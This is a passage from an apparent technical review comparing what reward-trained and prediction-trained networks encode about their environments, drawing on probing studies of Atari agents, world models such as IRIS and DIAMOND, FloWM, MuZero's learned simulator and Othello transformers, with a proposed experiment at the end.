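The reward-trained features did worse than those of an untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. Some of these agents had learned little. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent earned no reward, and its features scored 0.07, against 0.68 for the untrained network. But even without the five games in which the agent's average score was zero or negative, the reward-trained features averaged 0.26, against 0.35 for the untrained network. Training on reward apparently made the state of the game harder to read from the features, even in games that the agent had learned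 to play.

Anand and colleagues called this result preliminary. Many of the variables could take dozens of values, and the probe was scored on predicting the exact one, so an encoding that located the ball to within a few pixels could score badly. All the agents were trained with PPO, and Halvagal's results give reason to expect a different result from DQN. The predictive networks also learned from games played by the fully trained agents, while each PPO network learned from its own play as it improved. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that training an agent on reward alone will generally make the state of a game easy to read from its network.

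The predictive networks also had faults. Ignoring small objects adds little to the loss of a network trained to predict pixels, since a ten-pixel object fills only 0.03% of a 33,600-pixel frame. In Pong, an agent loses a point when it misses the ball, so training on reward gives it a much stronger reason to track the ball.

Another kind of self-supervised training is *contrastive*. The network encodes a frame and has to pick out which of several other frames came later. In the game Boxing, a network can choose correctly by using the on-screen clock and ignoring the boxers. The table compares pixel prediction with contrastive predictive coding (CPC) on frames from an agent that acted at random.

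| Variable in Boxing | Pixel prediction (F1) | CPC (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Player's horizontal position | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Opponent's horizontal position | 0.49 | 0.15 |

CPC relied on a shortcut even though it was trained without reward. It could solve its training task using the clock alone, so training did little to make it encode anything else, just as the opponent's paddle was enough for the agents in Pong. ST-DIM largely avoids this problem because it compares small patches of the image as well as whole frames, and most patches don't contain the clock.

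### Two predictive models of Breakout and Pong

More recent predictive networks can simulate a whole game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols of later frames. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image.

In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, but its vertical position with an r² of only 0.58 and 0.57. Probes on the raw pixels failed to find the ball, so both networks had made its position easier to read. Probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both networks, but also from the raw pixels, so these don't count as learned under Li and colleagues' definition.

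Prediction may contribute little to IRIS's encoding of the ball. Probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.83 from the component that compresses single frames, and the transformer that predicts later frames raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer may specialise in motion, which probes on single frames cannot fully measure.

Both networks scored higher in Pong, at 0.95 or above for the ball's position. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler images. The probes may also have estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so these networks need the test with an idle opponent too.

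Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions that the probes found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang does not report a control with random directions, or whether the predicted ball moved the way the push should have moved it. The evidence that IRIS uses these directions is therefore weaker than the evidence of use in the Sokoban experiments.

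We can't compare these results with Anand's to find out whether prediction works better than reward, because Zhang didn't probe any reward-trained networks and r² and F1 are different scales.

### Remembering objects that leave the view

Prediction should have an advantage when objects move out of sight, because a network can't forecast their return without remembering them. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested this with FloWM, a network trained to predict camera frames in a room where six coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls. FloWM watched 70 frames and then had to track the blocks for another 70 steps without seeing any new frames.

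FloWM's memory is a grid laid over the floor, and estimates of what it stored depended on the probe. A linear probe that read one cell at a time found the exact cell of 66% of the blocks that were out of view. A much larger probe that read the whole grid found 89%. The larger probe had 7 million weights for each block, more than half as many as FloWM itself, so it may have computed some of the positions instead of reading them from the memory. The same may be true of the decoder that drew floor plans from the blind navigators' memories.

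FloWM's memory also failed when the motion changed. Its designers built in five velocities, standing still and moving one cell per step in each of four directions. In a test that added other kinds of motion, FloWM found 73% of the out-of-view blocks that kept to the built-in velocities but only 4% of those moving diagonally. After further training on the new kinds of motion, it still found only 11% of the diagonal ones. A simple tracking program, which received the blocks' approximate positions from the simulator, found 93% of them.

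A network trained to predict can therefore hold a model of motion that works only within a narrow range. The main cause here was probably FloWM's design, since training on diagonal motion hardly helped. McMillen and Yilmaz did not test a reward-trained memory, so we can't tell from their results which objective would do better on this task.

### MuZero, a simulator trained on reward

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, falls between the two kinds of training. It searches ahead as AlphaZero does, but with a simulator that it has learned instead of the exact rules. An encoder h turns the current state s into a list of numbers z₀. A second network g then takes that code and an action, and produces the next code together with a predicted reward u:

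z₀ = h(s), (zₖ₊₁, uₖ) = g(zₖ, aₖ).

A third network estimates the value and the best move from each code. Training runs the simulator for several steps along a sequence of actions the agent took, then corrects the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. It never compares a code with what the agent observed. MuZero is therefore both model-based and reward-only.

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss pushes its simulator toward value equivalence. Their result covers only the policy that collected the data, so it doesn't establish how well the simulator evaluates other policies.

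*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of MuZero's learned simulator in three deterministic environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents for each environment and compared the total reward that the simulator predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was near zero over short sequences and grew with their length. The error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two environments, simulators from early in training also gave very inaccurate reward predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

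These errors limited planning. When He and colleagues stopped the policy network from guiding the search, planning with the learned simulator failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than planning with the true dynamics. The policy network apparently keeps the search among actions for which the simulator is accurate.

He and colleagues speculate that the simulator helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better way to represent values and policies. They cite de Vries and colleagues (2021), who found that MuZero's internal codes can drift far from the codes of the states that actually follow.

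MuZero's errors could come from its reward-based objective or from its data. A simulator trained to predict images from the same games would also have seen few examples of unlikely actions. Jinke He and colleagues didn't train one, but they suggest that a model that predicts observations might generalise better from limited data, because it gets more information from each step. They also warn that their results may not apply to versions of MuZero with additional training objectives.

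### What the Othello networks can tell us

A well-known 2023 study of the board game Othello seems to provide the missing comparison. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one transformer on the move lists of expert games and another on games of random legal moves. Probes recovered the board state much more accurately from the second. Some readers concluded that learning to play well damages a network's model of the board.

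However, both networks learned to predict the next move in a list, and neither was rewarded for winning. The researchers also had far more random games than expert ones, and expert games cover a narrower range of positions, so the gap may come from the amount or variety of the data.

Predicting expert moves probably requires at least as much information about the board as predicting random legal moves. A network trained on random games only has to work out which moves are legal, so it could treat two boards with the same legal moves alike. An expert may prefer different moves on those two boards, so a network that predicts expert moves has to tell the boards apart. A fair test of reward would train three networks of the same design on equal numbers of games: one to predict random moves, one to predict expert moves, and one to learn from winning and losing.

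### What next-token prediction has to preserve

Dalla Riva has extended the separation condition to networks that predict text. These networks predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, which is the context. Suppose the network encodes the state of the world W as a code X, and that the next token is Y and the context is C. The lowest average loss that the encoding allows is

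L = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even given the exact state. The second is the extra loss from merging states, which measures how much more information the full state contains about the next token than the code does. This loss is zero exactly when all states that share a code lead to the same next-token probabilities in essentially every training context.

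For example, suppose a network is trained on text that describes pools with 5 and 35 grams of salt equally often. In half of the contexts, the next word describes what happens to the frog's eggs, which die in both pools. In the other half, it describes the taste, which is "fresh" for one pool and "salty" for the other. A network that represents the two pools identically can only give each taste a probability of one half, which adds 1 bit of loss in each taste context, or 0.5 bits on average across all contexts. If every context were about eggs, merging the pools would not increase the loss.

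Prediction can thus also produce an interface if the training text never requires the network to distinguish two states. Adding new contexts can create a reason to distinguish them and never removes an existing one, but a rare context creates only a weak reason. If one context in 1,000 mentioned taste, merging the pools would increase the prediction loss by 0.001 bits. Dalla Riva predicts that pressure toward simpler encodings removes such distinctions first.

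Reward can provide a training signal for distinctions that barely affect prediction loss. Dalla Riva gives the example of code correctness, which may have little effect on which token comes next but can determine whether a model passes a test. Later training on test results could make the model encode correctness more reliably.

Like the original separation condition, the theorem is about the best possible encoding, not the one training will find. Dalla Riva checked the theory on small transformers, using the language of a text as the state of the world, and does not claim to have tested it on large models.

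### How many distinctions, and which ones

The theorem suggests that prediction differs from reward mainly in how many distinctions it requires. A robot that has to predict its position after each move in the maze must tell A1 from B1, although the two squares have the same value. With enough goals, reward requires the same distinction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which only the true model remains value equivalent. The models that Letcher and colleagues extracted from agents with several goals also support this.

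The number of distinctions seems to explain much of the difference in what an optimal network has to encode. But prediction does not always require encoding more than reward does. In the maze, the lamp switches at random, so its present state does not help predict the next image. A network trained only to predict can therefore ignore the lamp, while an agent rewarded for moving when the lamp is lit has to encode whether it is lit.

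The objectives also weight distinctions differently. Pixel prediction favours large objects, while reward favours whatever affects the score, however small. With limited training or capacity, these weights may matter more than the total number of distinctions.

Networks trained on the same reward task can arrange their representations differently. In Halvagal's maze, DQN and PPO both solved the same task but represented different pairs of states as similar. The same researchers gave a written description of a maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model trained mainly to predict text. States with the same best action had similar activations under every description they tried. States paired by the decision problem's symmetry had clearly similar activations only when the description laid out the maze's branching structure. Organising states by action is therefore not unique to agents trained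 on reward.

A direct test would train copies of one encoder on the same recorded experience. One copy would predict the next observation, and the others would learn action values for one goal, ten goals or a hundred. If the number of distinctions between states matters most, the difference that probes find between the predictive copy and the others should shrink as the number of goals grows. If a large difference remained even when the goals distinguished every state, the cause would have to be how the objectives weight those distinctions or how easily a network can learn from each objective.
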